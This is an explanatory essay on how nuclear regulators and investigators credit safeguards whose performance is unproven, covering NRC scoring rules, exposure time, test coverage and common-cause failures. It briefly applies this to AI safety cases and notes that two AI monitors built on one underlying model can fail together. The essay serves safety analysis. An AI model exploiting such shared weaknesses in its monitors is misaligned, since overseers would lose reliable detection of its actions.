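# Safeguards that were present but cannot be shown to have worked: how incident investigators and AI safety cases credit them

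## What it means to credit a safeguard

Chemical plants, nuclear facilities and aircraft depend on safeguards, which are devices, physical features, procedures or human actions meant to prevent an accident or limit its harm. When engineers estimate how likely an accident is, they lower the estimate for each safeguard against it, and that reduction is the safeguard's credit. Designers assign credit before a system runs. Investigators reassess it after a failure or near miss, when they must judge how much protection was left. Often, some of the remaining safeguards never had to act. Such a safeguard may appear on the drawings and in the maintenance plan while no test or record shows that it would have worked on the day. The same problem now arises for artificial intelligence, because developers of the most capable systems have begun to defend them with safety cases, which are structured arguments,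 supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

*FCSS Interim Staff Guidance-12, Revision 1* gives a small example of the problem. In this guidance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out which events the reactor fuel plants it licenses must report. One plant had a gas detector that protected people from nitrogen oxide fumes. The plant could not meet its legal safety requirements without the detector, so the licensee (the company that holds the plant's licence) had formally designated it an item relied on for safety (IROFS). In January the licensee calibrated the detector with a test gas of supposedly known strength. Several months later, the gas was found to have expired the previous September. No fumes had escaped in the meantime, but the licensee still had to assume that the detector had been degraded since its last functional test,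 and it reported this to the NRC. It later determined that the detector would have been able to do its job and withdrew the report.

The discovery about the test gas removed the licensee's grounds for trusting the detector but did not change the detector itself. The later evaluation restored those grounds. Power reactor operators also withdraw reports. NRC evaluated data on both submitted and retracted notifications before it issued a recent supplement to its reporting guidance for reactors.

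### Three questions about one detector

Anyone who wants to credit the detector has to ask whether it was present, whether it was in working order, and whether it would have stopped the accident.

An inspector can easily confirm that a detector is present by looking at the wall or checking the drawings and the plant's list of safety items, and in the NRC example nobody doubted that the detector was where it should be. But a detector that is present can still be failed or degraded. NRC calls an item failed if it is unavailable or cannot perform its intended safety function, and degraded if it has not failed but has lost some capability or reliability.

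To show that the detector was in working order, the licensee needs evidence of performance: a functional test, a valid calibration, or a time when the detector signaled in response to real gas. The expired test gas undermined this evidence. If the gas had changed strength in storage, a detector that matched it in January might have read too low when exposed to real fumes.

The last question is about the accident as much as the device. The Norwegian safety researcher Snorre Sklet also uses gas detectors to explain it. *Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006) separates a detector's reliability, which is the probability of a signal if gas reaches it, from its effectiveness, which depends on the type of detector, how many there are and where they are placed. Even a perfectly reliable detector is of little use in the wrong corner of the room. The glossary of the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS)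 in the United States likewise ties reliability to whether equipment operates according to its specification, and a specification can be wrong for the accident that occurs. Evidence of effectiveness therefore has to come from an analysis of the accident itself, covering how the gas would spread, how fast it would do harm and how long the response would take. Sklet also describes an active safeguard as a sensor, a decision and an action. A detector supplies only the sensing, so somebody must still hear the alarm and leave.

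NRC's guidance describes a safeguard that might have passed every test and still not have been enough. According to a plant's safety analysis, a fire under a propane tank would produce a jet of flame but no explosion, because the safety valves would relieve the pressure. A worker doubted this, and the staff investigated and found that aluminium tanks, which the plant used, are more likely to explode in a fire than steel ones. Nothing suggested that the valves were missing or broken, but the analysis had overestimated the protection they provided.

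Investigators cannot always tell a faulty device from a badly placed one. In another of NRC's examples, a small amount of uranium hexafluoride escaped while workers changed a cylinder, and the air monitors did not sound. Nasal smears from a worker who had been in the area suggested no significant intake, but urine samples later showed that he had taken in about 40 milligrams of uranium. NRC does not say whether the monitors were faulty or too little of the gas reached them to set them off.

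### The arithmetic of credit

How well a standby safeguard works can be seen only when it has to act. CCPS calls such an occasion a demand and defines it, in part, as "an opportunity to act, and thus, to fail". The safeguard's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it does not do its job when a demand occurs, so a value of 0.01 means one failure in a hundred demands. Sklet reproduces the four bands that an international standard for automatic safety systems uses for this probability, which range from between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 for the least strict level to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 for the strictest.

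Suppose that a dangerous upset occurs at a plant once in ten years, and that two safeguards stand between the upset and an accident. One fails 1 time in 100 and the other 1 time in 10. If they fail independently of each other, an accident needs the upset and both failures together, so the analyst multiplies:

0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per year

That is one accident in 10,000 years. If the analyst finds no good evidence for the weaker safeguard and refuses to credit it, its factor of 0.1 becomes 1, as if it were certain to fail. The estimate rises to one accident in 1,000 years, though the plant has not changed. This kind of multiplication is the core of layer of protection analysis. P2SAC, a process-safety centre at Purdue University, describes the method as taking one pair of cause and consequence at a time and applying preset values for the frequency of the cause and the failure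 probability of each layer.

Many nuclear plants do the same calculation with whole numbers. They score each probability by its power of ten, so 0.01 is −2 and 0.1 is −1, and add the scores instead of multiplying the probabilities. In the example, −1 for the upset, −2 for the first safeguard and −1 for the second add up to −4, or one in 10,000 again.

Multiplying the failure probabilities gives the wrong answer if the safeguards share a weakness. If whatever disables the better safeguard always disables the weaker one, for example because both use the same power supply, the chance of losing both is 0.01, not 0.001. The weaker safeguard then adds no protection, and the correct estimate is one accident in 1,000 years, the same as if the analyst had given that safeguard no credit.

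The inputs are also open to doubt. A safeguard that is needed once every ten years and has a failure probability of 0.01 per demand would fail about once in a thousand years. No single plant can confirm such a number from its own experience, so analysts rely on tests and on records of similar equipment. They also assume that the plant maintains its own equipment. ERA's *Level of confidence of a safety barrier* (2022), a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency that draws on a handbook of chemical accidents, separates a "design" value from an "operational" one. The design value assumes that maintenance keeps the safeguard as good as when it was installed. The operational value accounts for how the site actually manages safety, and it can be worse if an audit finds problems. An investigator usually needs the operational value but often has only the design value.

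### Judging a safeguard after the event

Sklet regards judging barriers as more manageable for an investigator than for a designer, who has to consider many possible accidents, most of which will never begin. The investigator has only one sequence of events to consider, and part of it has already happened. Because the upset has already occurred, its frequency of 0.1 per year also drops out of the calculation, leaving the conditional probability that events would have gone on from that point to an accident.

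NRC's *Assessment of the Risk Resulting from a Potential Safety Noncompliance* (2025), a manual for inspectors of fuel facilities, puts this into practice. If the initiating event occurred, the inspector leaves the line for its frequency blank and counts only what stood between the event and the accident. The same two safeguards then give very different figures before and after an upset:

| What the assessor accepts | Accidents expected, before any upset | Chance of an accident, once the upset has happened |
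|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| Only the better one | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100 |
| The better one failed; the weaker one receives credit | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 10 |
| The better one failed; the weaker one receives no credit | 1 in 10 years | Certain |

The bottom two rows tend to apply to investigations, since these usually begin with a known failure. With one safeguard gone, the result depends entirely on the other. That safeguard may have looked like a minor extra in the design, but if it is credited, the near miss had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster. If it isn't, the near miss should, on paper, have ended in disaster.

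Investigators can use "certain" for an event that hurt nobody because they are estimating its significance, which is how close the failure brought the system to a serious accident, whatever harm followed. If they counted the harmless outcome, every near miss would score zero. The NRC accepts that there will be some physical reason why an accident did not happen, but its inspectors may not credit that reason if the licensee did nothing to ensure it. For example, they may not credit a tank for being nearly empty if the plant's procedures would have allowed it to be full.

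One of NRC's sample worksheets scores the likelihood of an uncontrolled chain reaction in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle uranium. The accident requires both too much uranium and too much moderator, a material such as water that helps the reaction along. The plant relied on workers to limit each of the two, and each limit scored −2, for a total of −4. When the limit on moderator failed, only the −2 for the uranium limit remained, and the inspector marked an accident as "unlikely". In a second version of the worksheet, the inspector also credits the glovebox's size and shape, which the plant had documented and maintained as a safety feature, with another −2. This returns the total to −4 and changes the mark to "highly unlikely". (The labels presumably follow the plant's own scale, because a chance of 1 in 100 would count as "not unlikely" in the manual's general table.)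 For an accident this serious, an "unlikely" result sends the violation into NRC's escalated enforcement process, so the extra credit also affects the company. A feature like the glovebox's size and shape must meet separate legal tests before it can count.

In the first version of the manual, NRC (2012) told inspectors to determine the change in risk that a violation had caused. In the current version, NRC tells them to determine the risk that remained after the event and expressly sets the change aside. Two plants might each end up one safeguard away from an accident, with a 1 in 10 chance that the safeguard fails, though one plant had been very safe before and the other mediocre. The event at the very safe plant is worse if measured by the change in risk, but the two events are equally serious if measured by the remaining risk, which seems the better measure of how close each plant came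 to an accident.

The gas detector differs because no fumes ever escaped. The detector was in doubt but no demand was placed on it, so the frequency of demands stays in the calculation. The calculation also depends on how long the plant may have gone without protection, which assessors call the exposure time. If fumes escape once in ten years and the detector was out of order for six months, the chance that a release fell within those months is about 1 in 20. The NRC handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) covers how to model exposure time, and the result depends heavily on how often the plant tests its equipment.

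### Failed, worked, or unknown

Investigators give no credit to a safeguard that did nothing when it was needed, or that they found in pieces. A safeguard that acted and stopped the accident sequence gets credit for that one demand, though a single success is weak evidence that it would work 99 times in 100. The doubtful cases are safeguards that were further along the path to the accident and were never called on. Sklet cites a 1999 US Department of Energy workbook that lists these separately in an accident investigation, as barriers that were in place but not used.

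When a safeguard cannot be shown to have worked, its performance is unknown to the investigator, even though it may have worked fully. The detector with the doubtful calibration either could or could not sense fumes throughout those months. If an assessor gives it half the usual credit, or none, that credit reflects the strength of the evidence that it worked. The NRC tells its inspectors that once a control is eligible for credit, the only relevant consideration is how much assurance they have that it will be present when needed to perform its function.

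When European aviation authorities score an incident, they give a barrier the same credit whether it is known or only assumed to have remained. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020), an assessor rates an incident by the worst accident it could likely have become and how close it came to that accident, regardless of the actual outcome. To measure closeness, the assessor identifies the barrier that stopped the incident, then marks each barrier beyond it as remaining or failed, and as "known" or "assumed". Barriers that stopped the incident or remained earn points, and more points mean the incident was further from the accident.

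In one example, two airliners are on course for a collision that could kill more than 100 people, but the crew notices in time. Crew awareness is worth 2 points. The later barriers are the warning systems, worth 3, and late recovery and "protections" (a category that includes providence), worth 1 each. If the assessor assumes that all of these remained, the total is 7, and the Commission's tables class the incident as an elevated risk with a value of 100. If the assessor assumes that the warning systems would have failed, the total drops to 4 and the incident becomes a high risk with a value of 10,000. The warning systems did nothing in either case because the crew acted first. The American licensee with the expired test gas could not choose between such assumptions and had to treat its detector as degraded until it could show otherwise.

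## Which controls count after a failure at a nuclear fuel facility

The licensee with the expired test gas had to decide whether to report its detector, while the inspector with the glovebox had to decide how close a plant had come to a criticality accident, an uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction. The NRC treats these as separate decisions, and also decides separately whether the licensee broke a rule. A control that counts towards one decision may not count towards another.

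Chapter 2606 of the NRC's inspection manual, last revised in June 2025, deals with how close the plant came to an accident. Inspectors start from the licensee's integrated safety analysis, in which the licensee identifies the accidents that could happen at the plant, the sequence of events that would lead to each, and the controls meant to prevent it.

### What makes something a control

The NRC uses the word "control" only for equipment or human actions that the licensee had formally recognised, documented, put into effect and maintained before the failure. A control must also be able to prevent or limit the accident. An entire fire protection programme can qualify, but a thick wall between workers and a hazard does not if nobody at the plant recorded that safety depended on it.

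A credited control is one that the licensee documents and maintains for the accident sequence in question. The limit on uranium in the glovebox is an example, because the plant's analysis lists it against that sequence. An uncredited control is also documented and maintained, but the licensee did not rely on it for this sequence. *Evaluation of Risk Significance Associated with Apparent Violations* (Sabisch, 2015) gives an example from Nuclear Fuel Services, a US company where Sabisch managed licensing. After a failure that could have let a hazardous solution leak, the company argued that its security patrols regularly passed through the area and would have noticed a puddle or a smell. The patrols presumably existed to guard the site, but they might also have caught a leak.

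An unanalysed condition is a plant state that the safety analysis does not cover. In one NRC example, a licensee found a crack in the floor of an area where it processed uranium solution. It knew of earlier spills there, so it took soil samples. These showed that uranium had collected beneath the floor, where nobody had analysed the danger. A condition is not "unanalysed" if the licensee had considered it and recorded that it was not credible or was covered by another case.

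The NRC calls a lucky circumstance that nobody had ensured, such as the nearly empty tank in the previous section, an as-found condition. A tank too small to hold a dangerous amount of uranium solution may contain at least as much solution on the day of the failure as the nearly empty one, but it can receive credit if the plant documents its size as a safety feature and stops anyone from replacing it with a bigger one.

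Some facts of nature fall between a control and a lucky circumstance. For example, liquid does not run uphill by itself, even if the plant's records are poor. The NRC calls this the natural and credible course of events. Inspectors may credit it if the licensee's approved method of analysis allows them to and the licensee justifies it with measurements or physical arguments. They may do the same for an enabling event, which is a further event that must happen before the accident sequence can continue and may well not happen.

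Before NRC wrote the chapter, its inspectors found that US plants which enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion were misusing the double contingency principle, under which a criticality accident should need at least two independent and unlikely changes in the process. NRC's *NMSS-0021* describes how the plants counted an "unlikely event" as one of the two without setting up any specific control that made it unlikely. At the Portsmouth plant, one such event was the failure of a bank of evaporators that had a history of failing. NRC reasoned that few events are unlikely by nature, apart from earthquakes, floods and the like. Usually some feature of the plant makes an event unlikely, and the plant cannot protect that feature from change if nobody has identified it. NRC rated the evaporator issue itself as having low safety significance.

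### Reporting, significance and compliance

The rules for reporting are the narrowest. When a licensee decides whether to report a failure, NRC lets it rely only on IROFS that appear in the summary of its safety analysis. A licensee that finds a failed or degraded IROFS must report it, with three exceptions:

- The summary shows that the remaining IROFS are enough to meet the legal safety requirements.
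- IROFS that the licensee listed for other accident sequences also protect against this one. They must have been physically in place where the event occurred, and available and reliable when it occurred.
- The degraded IROFS still has enough capability to meet the requirements.

All of these exceptions depend on IROFS. None of them lets in an ordinary control, however well the plant looks after it.

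If a plant loses all its controls, so that a release or a criticality accident becomes possible, it has one hour to tell the NRC. If IROFS from another accident sequence were still protecting it, the plant may have 24 hours instead.

Whether a licensee must report an unanalysed condition depends partly on whether an event occurred. If one did, the licensee must presume that the event could have had serious consequences until it can show otherwise. If the licensee had identified no items relied on for safety (IROFS) for such an event, it starts by assuming that none was available. If an audit or test revealed the condition and no event occurred, the licensee need not report it as long as the available IROFS are sufficient. The NRC treats the two cases differently because an event actually challenges the plant's safety arrangements.

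These rules may change. NRC (2026) proposed broad changes to its fuel-cycle regulations in June, which would revise the reporting requirements, according to Power Magazine.

NRC counts many more controls when it assesses the significance of a failure. Inspectors should credit every formally established control that bears on the situation. Whether the licensee had designated a control as an item relied on for safety (IROFS) matters only insofar as it affects the care the control receives. Inspectors may also credit a control whose relevance nobody noticed until after the failure, such as one the plant maintained against a different accident. But the control must already have been in place, documented and maintained.

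Inspectors can decide whether to consider such controls, and the NRC tells them not to spend undue resources on doing so. The licensee must show that the control applied to the accident, was available and was reliable. A control that would have worked may therefore receive no credit if the licensee argued for it badly or not at all.

The regulations require a licensee to designate every control it needs to meet the legal safety requirements as an item relied on for safety (IROFS). If a plant turns out to have needed a control that was never designated, the licensee has broken this rule, and NRC treats the violation as more than minor. The undesignated control can still reduce the significance of the event, which is a reason to treat the violation less severely.

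### How much credit a control earns

Once inspectors accept that a control applies, they must score it using the licensee's own approved method. NRC bases the score mainly on the management measures that the licensee actually applied, rather than those it was supposed to apply. These measures include maintenance, testing, training, audits and configuration management, which prevents anyone from altering equipment without a safety review. If inspectors are unsure of the score, they choose the more cautious value.

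Several of NRC's examples use the whole-number scores from the previous section, where −2 means a 1 in 100 probability of failure. The method comes from NRC's *Standard Review Plan for Fuel Cycle Facilities License Applications* (2015), which guides the agency's reviewers. A passive control, which protects by its physical form without moving parts or human action, may score −3 to −4 if it is highly reliable. If the licensee overlooked the control in its analysis but had the required measures in place, inspectors can still give it a score in that range. If the measures were too weak to ensure high reliability, inspectors might reduce the score to −2. If the licensee never recognised the control in advance and did not apply the measures that a better score requires, the best score it can get is −1, because without good configuration management and audits someone may change the control or stop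 maintaining it.

The same piece of steel in the same condition could therefore be rated as failing once in 10,000 demands or once in 10, depending on how the plant looked after it.

Another example is how long a failure can go unnoticed. If the licensee must check a control every month, a hidden failure lasts at most about a tenth of a year, which scores −1 as a power of ten. If the licensee mistakenly checks it only once a year, the failure can last a full year, which scores 0. Suppose the control fails unnoticed once in ten years (−1), and an upset that only this control could stop occurs once in 100 years (−2). With monthly checks, the total is −1 − 1 − 2 = −4, or one accident in 10,000 years. With yearly checks, it is −3, or one in 1,000 years. The missed checks make the estimated accident frequency ten times higher, even if the control never failed.

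Changes in how the plant operates can also make dangerous mistakes more frequent. If workers handle 100 batches a year and make a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 batches, they make one such mistake every ten years on average. At 1,000 batches a year, they make one every year. The NRC tells inspectors to allow for this kind of increase, even if the workers are as careful as before.

All of these adjustments concern whether the control would have been present and working. Before scoring a control, inspectors must decide, yes or no, whether it could have stopped this particular accident. This makes it hard to score a well-maintained control that would have stopped only some versions of the accident.

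### Checking the glovebox example

In the NRC's example, the operators' limit on moderator failed. Crediting only the uranium limit after that failure gave a likelihood rating of "unlikely", and crediting the glovebox as well changed it to "highly unlikely".

The glovebox makes a chain reaction harder to sustain because its size and layout limit how many escaping neutrons are reflected back into the uranium. The licensee had calculated its limits as if water surrounded the uranium on all sides, which would reflect much more. The licensee also showed that the worst credible contents, 10 kg of uranium-235 and 5 kg of water, could not sustain a chain reaction, with an approved margin to spare. The summary of its safety analysis mentioned only the two operator limits, but the full analysis stated that an accident would also require exceeding the glovebox's size.

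NRC classes the glovebox as a credited control because the full analysis already relied on it, which makes it an easier case than the security patrols. However, the worksheet does not describe it as an item relied on for safety (IROFS). Unless the plant had listed it as one, the licensee could not have counted it when deciding whether to report the event.

The two ratings are harder to justify. The chapter contains a table of numerical thresholds, in which an accident is "highly unlikely" below 1 in 100,000 per year, "unlikely" from there up to 1 in 10,000, and "not unlikely" above that. Another table rates combinations of controls by type. It distinguishes passive controls, active ones such as automatic valves, and administrative ones, which depend on people following a rule. The two tables give these results for the glovebox:

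| Protection in place | Total score | Rating in NRC's worksheets | By the numerical thresholds | By type of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both operator limits, before the failure | −4 | None given | Borderline between "unlikely" and "not unlikely" | Not unlikely |
| Uranium limit only | −2 | Unlikely | Not unlikely | Not unlikely |
| Uranium limit and glovebox | −4 | Highly unlikely | Borderline between "unlikely" and "not unlikely" | Highly unlikely |

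The "highly unlikely" rating for the uranium limit and the glovebox together is the only worksheet rating that matches either table, and it matches only when the inspector goes by type of control. Under the numerical thresholds, that rating requires a total better than −5. To reach it, the glovebox would need a score of −4, the top of the range for passive controls, but NRC gave it −2.

Other rules in the chapter support the idea that the ratings come from the plant's own scale. NRC tells inspectors to use the licensee's approved method where they can and the general tables where they cannot. It also considers a plant unacceptable for long-term operation if a criticality accident is more likely than "highly unlikely". A plant that depended on two operator limits totaling −4 must therefore have had a scale on which −4 was "highly unlikely", and on that scale −2 could well be "unlikely". But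 the worksheets do not show the scale, and the form refers the inspector to the general thresholds.

The units are also inconsistent. The thresholds are yearly frequencies, but once the moderator limit has failed, the remaining −2 is a 1 in 100 chance that the uranium limit fails too, not a rate of once in 100 years. The worksheet labels this −2 a frequency but justifies it as a probability of failure, although NRC warns inspectors elsewhere in the chapter to keep the two separate.

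The choice of scale changes how serious a continuing condition is judged to be. When only the uranium limit remains, an accident is "unlikely" on the worksheet, which would make a continuing condition a "significant safety concern" in NRC's terms. An accident is "not unlikely" in both general tables, which would make the condition an "immediate" safety concern. NRC suggests that inspectors may want to cross-check a rating with more than one method, which would have exposed the disagreement here. A third table, for plants that rely on double contingency, would not settle the disagreement. In that table, an accident is again "not unlikely" with the uranium limit alone. With the glovebox added, it is "highly unlikely" if the uranium limit has a substantial safety margin and "unlikely" otherwise.

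### How the rules have changed since 2012

The first version of the chapter, NRC's *Assessment of the Change in Risk Resulting from a Violation* (2012), already allowed credit for uncredited controls, but only if the licensee implemented them to the same standard as its designated controls. A failed or degraded item relied on for safety (IROFS) normally scored 0. If inspectors thought a degraded IROFS deserved partial credit, they were not supposed to base the violation on it.

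NRC staff worked through three cases in a slide presentation with almost the same title, *Assessment of the Change in Risk Resulting From a Violation*. In one case, uranium solution had got into an unexpected place and could have flowed back into a vessel whose shape made a chain reaction possible. Two controls could have prevented this. The staff gave −2 to one, an IROFS for another accident sequence, and no credit to the other, an ordinary control without adequate management measures. They also gave −1 for the loss of pressure in the line and the height of the vessel, which stood 30 feet above the solution. The height difference received more credit than the ordinary control because the staff could count on it without maintenance records.

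Even under these terms, uncredited controls could considerably change the severity of a violation. NRC ranks violations from Level I, the most serious, to Level IV. In NRC's 2012 examples, a plant that lost its IROFS against a criticality accident and had nothing to replace them received a Level II violation, while one that could show that other suitable controls had replaced all its lost IROFS received a Level IV.

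Nuclear Fuel Services used the 2012 version after two events in 2014, both of which NRC had initially classed as apparent Level II violations. In the first, an operator misused two spring-return valves that were IROFS, which prevented them from performing their safety function. According to Sabisch, this lasted less than a minute, while a leak would have taken about 90 minutes to cause an intermediate exposure and about ten hours to cause a severe one. The company also cited several uncredited controls, including the patrols, the smell of the solution, the supervisor's frequent rounds and the presence of people in the building at the time. Inspectors independently confirmed that a serious accident had remained "highly unlikely", and NRC closed the case at Level IV without a fine.

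In the second event, a steel sleeve around a temperature sensor leaked a little uranium solution into an electrical junction box. Nobody had analysed this path, which might have carried uranium through the conduit to a place where it could start a chain reaction. The company argued that the sleeve let very little solution through, that any leak would damage the circuit and attract attention (as it did), and that staff would notice the missing material long before a dangerous amount had escaped. NRC disputed some of the company's assumptions and values but again arrived at "highly unlikely" and Level IV.

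This is the company's own account, and it omits which of the claimed controls NRC accepted. The timing alone may have decided the valve case, since the 2012 rules allowed inspectors to lower the severity of a short violation. Some of the other claims look weak. The presence of people in the building at the time is close to an as-found condition, unless a plant rule required the building to be staffed. The supervisor's rounds would need supporting documents. The smell is a physical property of the solution, so the company could have defended it as part of the natural course of events. Sabisch advised other licensees to study the chapter before anything goes wrong and to start their own assessment as soon as NRC considers escalated enforcement. Because the burden of justification is on the licensee, a well-prepared company has an advantage that has little to do with how safe its plant was.

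Before NRC rewrote the chapter in 2016, inspectors commonly debated whether to give an IROFS or another type of control "full credit" or "partial credit". NRC told them instead to score each control by its actual reliability and the measures applied to it, whatever its type. An ordinary control no longer had to match an IROFS to receive any credit. NRC also added the explicit rule against crediting as-found conditions in this version, two years after the events at Nuclear Fuel Services.

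The 2016 version still limited generous scoring. Inspectors' initial assessment could include only IROFS and other credited controls. They could consider uncredited controls later, in a provisional and then a final assessment, but if the result differed from the initial one, they had to consult NRC's Office of Enforcement. NRC explained that factors beyond the credited controls were inherently difficult to judge.

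NRC removed the stages and the compulsory consultation in 2025. Inspectors now assess the risk while still at the plant, as far as practical, and examine credited and uncredited controls straight away. NRC made the change to implement the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 US law intended to make nuclear regulation more efficient. It expects the new procedure to avoid unnecessary escalated enforcement and save its staff up to 100 hours for each case avoided.

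Early inspection helps because inspectors can look at the equipment before anyone repairs or changes it. But an uncredited control can now reduce the rating from the start, without a first assessment that leaves it out. NRC encourages inspectors to involve a senior risk analyst when they credit several uncredited controls or when the rating changes substantially, for example from "not unlikely" to "highly unlikely", as it does for the glovebox in the table by type of control. Involving the analyst is optional, whereas consulting the Office of Enforcement was required.

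The 2025 revision also relaxed the treatment of natural events. In 2016, the NRC had ruled that an assessment could never rest solely on the natural and credible course of events. The revision removed that sentence, and whether inspectors may consider such events now depends on the licensee's approved method. In the table for double contingency, however, natural events are still rated no better than "not unlikely" when they are the only protection left.

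## Estimating whether a safeguard was working at the time

A score such as −2 describes how a control performs over many demands. An investigator looking at a particular failure also needs to know whether the control was working on a given day, or how many days it was not. When equipment that runs all the time stops, somebody usually notices. Standby equipment, such as an emergency pump, can fail unnoticed and stay failed until a test or a demand exposes the fault. The NRC's handbook on operational events, last revised in December 2025, describes how the agency's analysts estimate how long such equipment at power reactors had been failed before the fault was found.

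### Dating a failure that nobody saw

Suppose a technician tests a standby pump on day 0 and it runs. On day 20 the plant has an upset, which another safeguard ends before the pump is needed. On day 30 the technician tests the pump again and it does not start. The investigator of the upset wants to know whether the pump would have started on day 20.

If the pump fails at a small constant rate λ per day, the chance that it has failed by day s is 1 − e^(−λs), which is almost exactly λs as long as λs is small. The test on day 30 showed that the pump had failed by then. Given that fact, the chance that it had already failed on day 20 is

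(λ × 20) / (λ × 30) = 20/30, or about 0.67

The investigator does not need to know the pump's failure rate, because it cancels out. The pump was equally likely to fail on any day of the month, and 20 of the 30 days came before the upset. The probability that it had already failed when the upset occurred is therefore about two in three, even though it normally fails once in 100 demands.

The result doesn't hold if the pump was more likely to fail on some days than on others. If the technician left a valve in the wrong position after the test on day 0, the pump was useless all month, and the chance that it had already failed by day 20 is 1. If lightning destroyed its motor on day 25, the chance is 0 (leaving aside the ordinary 1 in 100). Wear has a milder effect. If the failure rate rises in proportion to the time since the test, the chance is (20/30)², or 0.44. The chance is higher for a very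 unreliable device, because it probably failed early in the month. If it fails once every ten days on average, the chance is 0.91.

Most failures are discovered when no upset has happened, so NRC's analysts usually want to know how long the component was unable to work (the exposure time), rather than whether it would have worked on a particular day. They use t for the time between the component's last successful operation, in a test or an unplanned demand, and the failed operation or the discovery of the fault. If the component broke during or just after its last success, the exposure time includes all of t. If it could have broken at any point since, the exposure time includes only t/2, because a failure that is equally likely on every day falls halfway through the period on average. Analysts normally add the repair time, which lasts until the component passes a test after the repair. For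 the technician's pump, if t was 30 days and the repair took two, the exposure time would be 32 days under the first rule and 17 under the second.

Evidence for using the whole of t includes an operator's mistake while shutting the component down, a defective spare part that passed its initial test, and an unnoticed pressure surge in the pipes. Corrosion and general wear point to t/2. The NRC also uses the whole of t when the cause is unknown, which is stricter than the evidence alone would justify. An analyst who thought a pump was equally likely to have broken during its last operation or at a random time afterward would use three-quarters of t. But the rule gives plants a reason to investigate thoroughly, because a convincing account of gradual corrosion can halve the time counted and nearly halve the estimated risk.

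Some equipment must keep running after it starts. NRC's risk models usually require 24 hours of operation, while a routine test may last only a few. In one of NRC's examples, a component runs for four hours in each monthly test from January and fails at the end of September, after 36 hours of running in total. If it deteriorates only while running, it had less than 24 hours of life left from April onwards, so NRC counts six months of exposure. The component passed every test before September, but those tests showed only that it could run for four hours.

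Analysts usually count at most one year of a fault's duration, even if a design fault has existed since construction, and mention the longer duration as a qualitative factor. They also leave out periods when the reactor was shut down, unless the plant's licence conditions required the component during shutdown.

### What a passed test leaves unknown

If the pump had started on day 30, the investigator could normally assume that it would also have started on day 20. That assumption could be wrong if somebody repaired the pump in between or the fault was intermittent, but records can often rule these out. A harder problem is that a test can reveal only some kinds of fault. The share of dangerous faults it reveals is called its test coverage.

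Take a safeguard that suffers 0.02 dangerous failures a year. The plant tests it once a year and replaces it after ten years. If the test found every fault, a fault would stay hidden for half a year on average, and the average probability of failure on demand would be

0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

Now suppose that the test finds only 70% of faults. Those faults arise at a rate of 0.014 a year and still last half a year on average. The other 30% arise at 0.006 a year and stay until the plant replaces the safeguard, which is five years on average:

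0.014 × 0.5 + 0.006 × 5 = 0.007 + 0.03 = 0.037

Assuming a perfect test understates the safeguard's probability of failure by almost a factor of four. Testing more often hardly helps, because monthly tests reduce the 0.007 to about 0.0006 but leave the 0.03 unchanged.

An investigator who knows the safeguard's age can make a better estimate than the average gives. Just after the safeguard passes a test in its ninth year, the chance that it has a fault the test cannot find is about 0.006 × 9, or 0.054. A later pass therefore restores credit only for the faults that the test would have revealed. The gas detector's calibration with expired test gas had much the same limitation.

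### Partial faults and faults that disappear

Analysts also have to date and score equipment that was degraded but not completely broken. The NRC classifies such cases by whether the component could still have done what the risk model requires of it. A pump that vibrates and delivers 500 gallons a minute instead of its rated 600 has not failed if 500 is enough. An emergency diesel generator that takes 20 seconds to start and pick up its electrical load, when the rules allow 10, may have to be reported to the regulator, but in the risk model it still worked if the power arrived in time. "Inoperable" is a regulatory term, and equipment labeled that way may still be physically able to do its job.

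When a fault weakened the component, analysts can raise its failure probability based on an engineering analysis, for example of how a crack grows. They can instead change what counts as success. If any one of three pumps is normally enough but one has lost pressure, they might require two in the model. A short test can also reveal a slow fault, such as an oil leak. The analyst then works out whether the oil would have lasted the required running time and counts the pump as failed if it would not.

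The NRC accepts that analysts tend to treat a fault of unknown severity as a complete failure, and considers this reasonable if it makes little difference to the result. If the difference is large, the analyst should state the assumption clearly and may include the uncertainty about severity in the calculation.

A component may also fail a test and then work on every retry. If nobody can find the cause, NRC tells analysts to assume that the component had failed for a period such as one test interval, but that operators could have recovered it. Analysts also check other plants' reports for similar cases, because a repeated pattern may justify a higher failure probability. If the component failed in the same unexplained way during an unplanned demand, analysts enter it as failed for that event, though they may still account for possible recovery by operators.

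### What one failure says about an identical device

Plants often install two or three identical devices so that if one fails, another can take over. When one does fail, investigators have reason to trust the others less, even if those never had to act, because all of them may share a design error, a bad batch of parts or a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake on each. Failures that arise from a shared source are called common-cause failures, and developers who run two AI monitors on the same underlying model face the same risk.

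Suppose each device fails in 1 of 100 demands, and that 5% of failures have a cause that disables both. If one device has failed, there is a 0.05 chance that the cause was shared and the twin has failed as well. In the remaining 95% of cases, the twin still has its ordinary failure probability of about 0.01:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 0.06

The failure of one device has made the other about six times as likely to fail, though nobody has touched it.

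The NRC uses a more detailed version of this calculation, the alpha factor model, which estimates from past failures how often an event disables exactly one, two or three members of a group. Its example is a group of three emergency diesel generators, of which only one is needed. Each has a probability of about 0.027 of failing to keep running. About 1.1% of failure events disable exactly two generators, and about 0.35% disable all three. Before any failure, the chance of losing all three with a shared cause involved is about 0.0001. Once one has failed, the chance of losing the other two in this way is about 0.0039, or about 37 times higher. If the first generator is instead out of service for planned maintenance, that chance is about 0.00025, because planned maintenance is not evidence of a shared fault.

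How the analyst classifies the fault therefore matters a great deal. If the analyst calls one generator degraded and raises its failure probability to 0.1, the chance of losing all three through shared causes rises only from 0.000105 to 0.000116. NRC acknowledges that its models limit this adjustment because they leave the probability of shared failures unchanged. If failures of the degraded generator were as likely to have a shared cause as other failures, the figure would be about 0.1 × 0.0039, or 0.00039, more than three times the model's figure.

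After a device fails, nuclear plants commonly test its twin and find that it works. The NRC requires plants to establish that the twin is operable, but does not let analysts lower the estimated probability of a shared failure because the twin passed. It reasons that shared failures are rare even after one device has failed, so the twin would normally pass anyway. Crediting the pass would remove from the calculation the small chance of a shared failure that could have had serious consequences.

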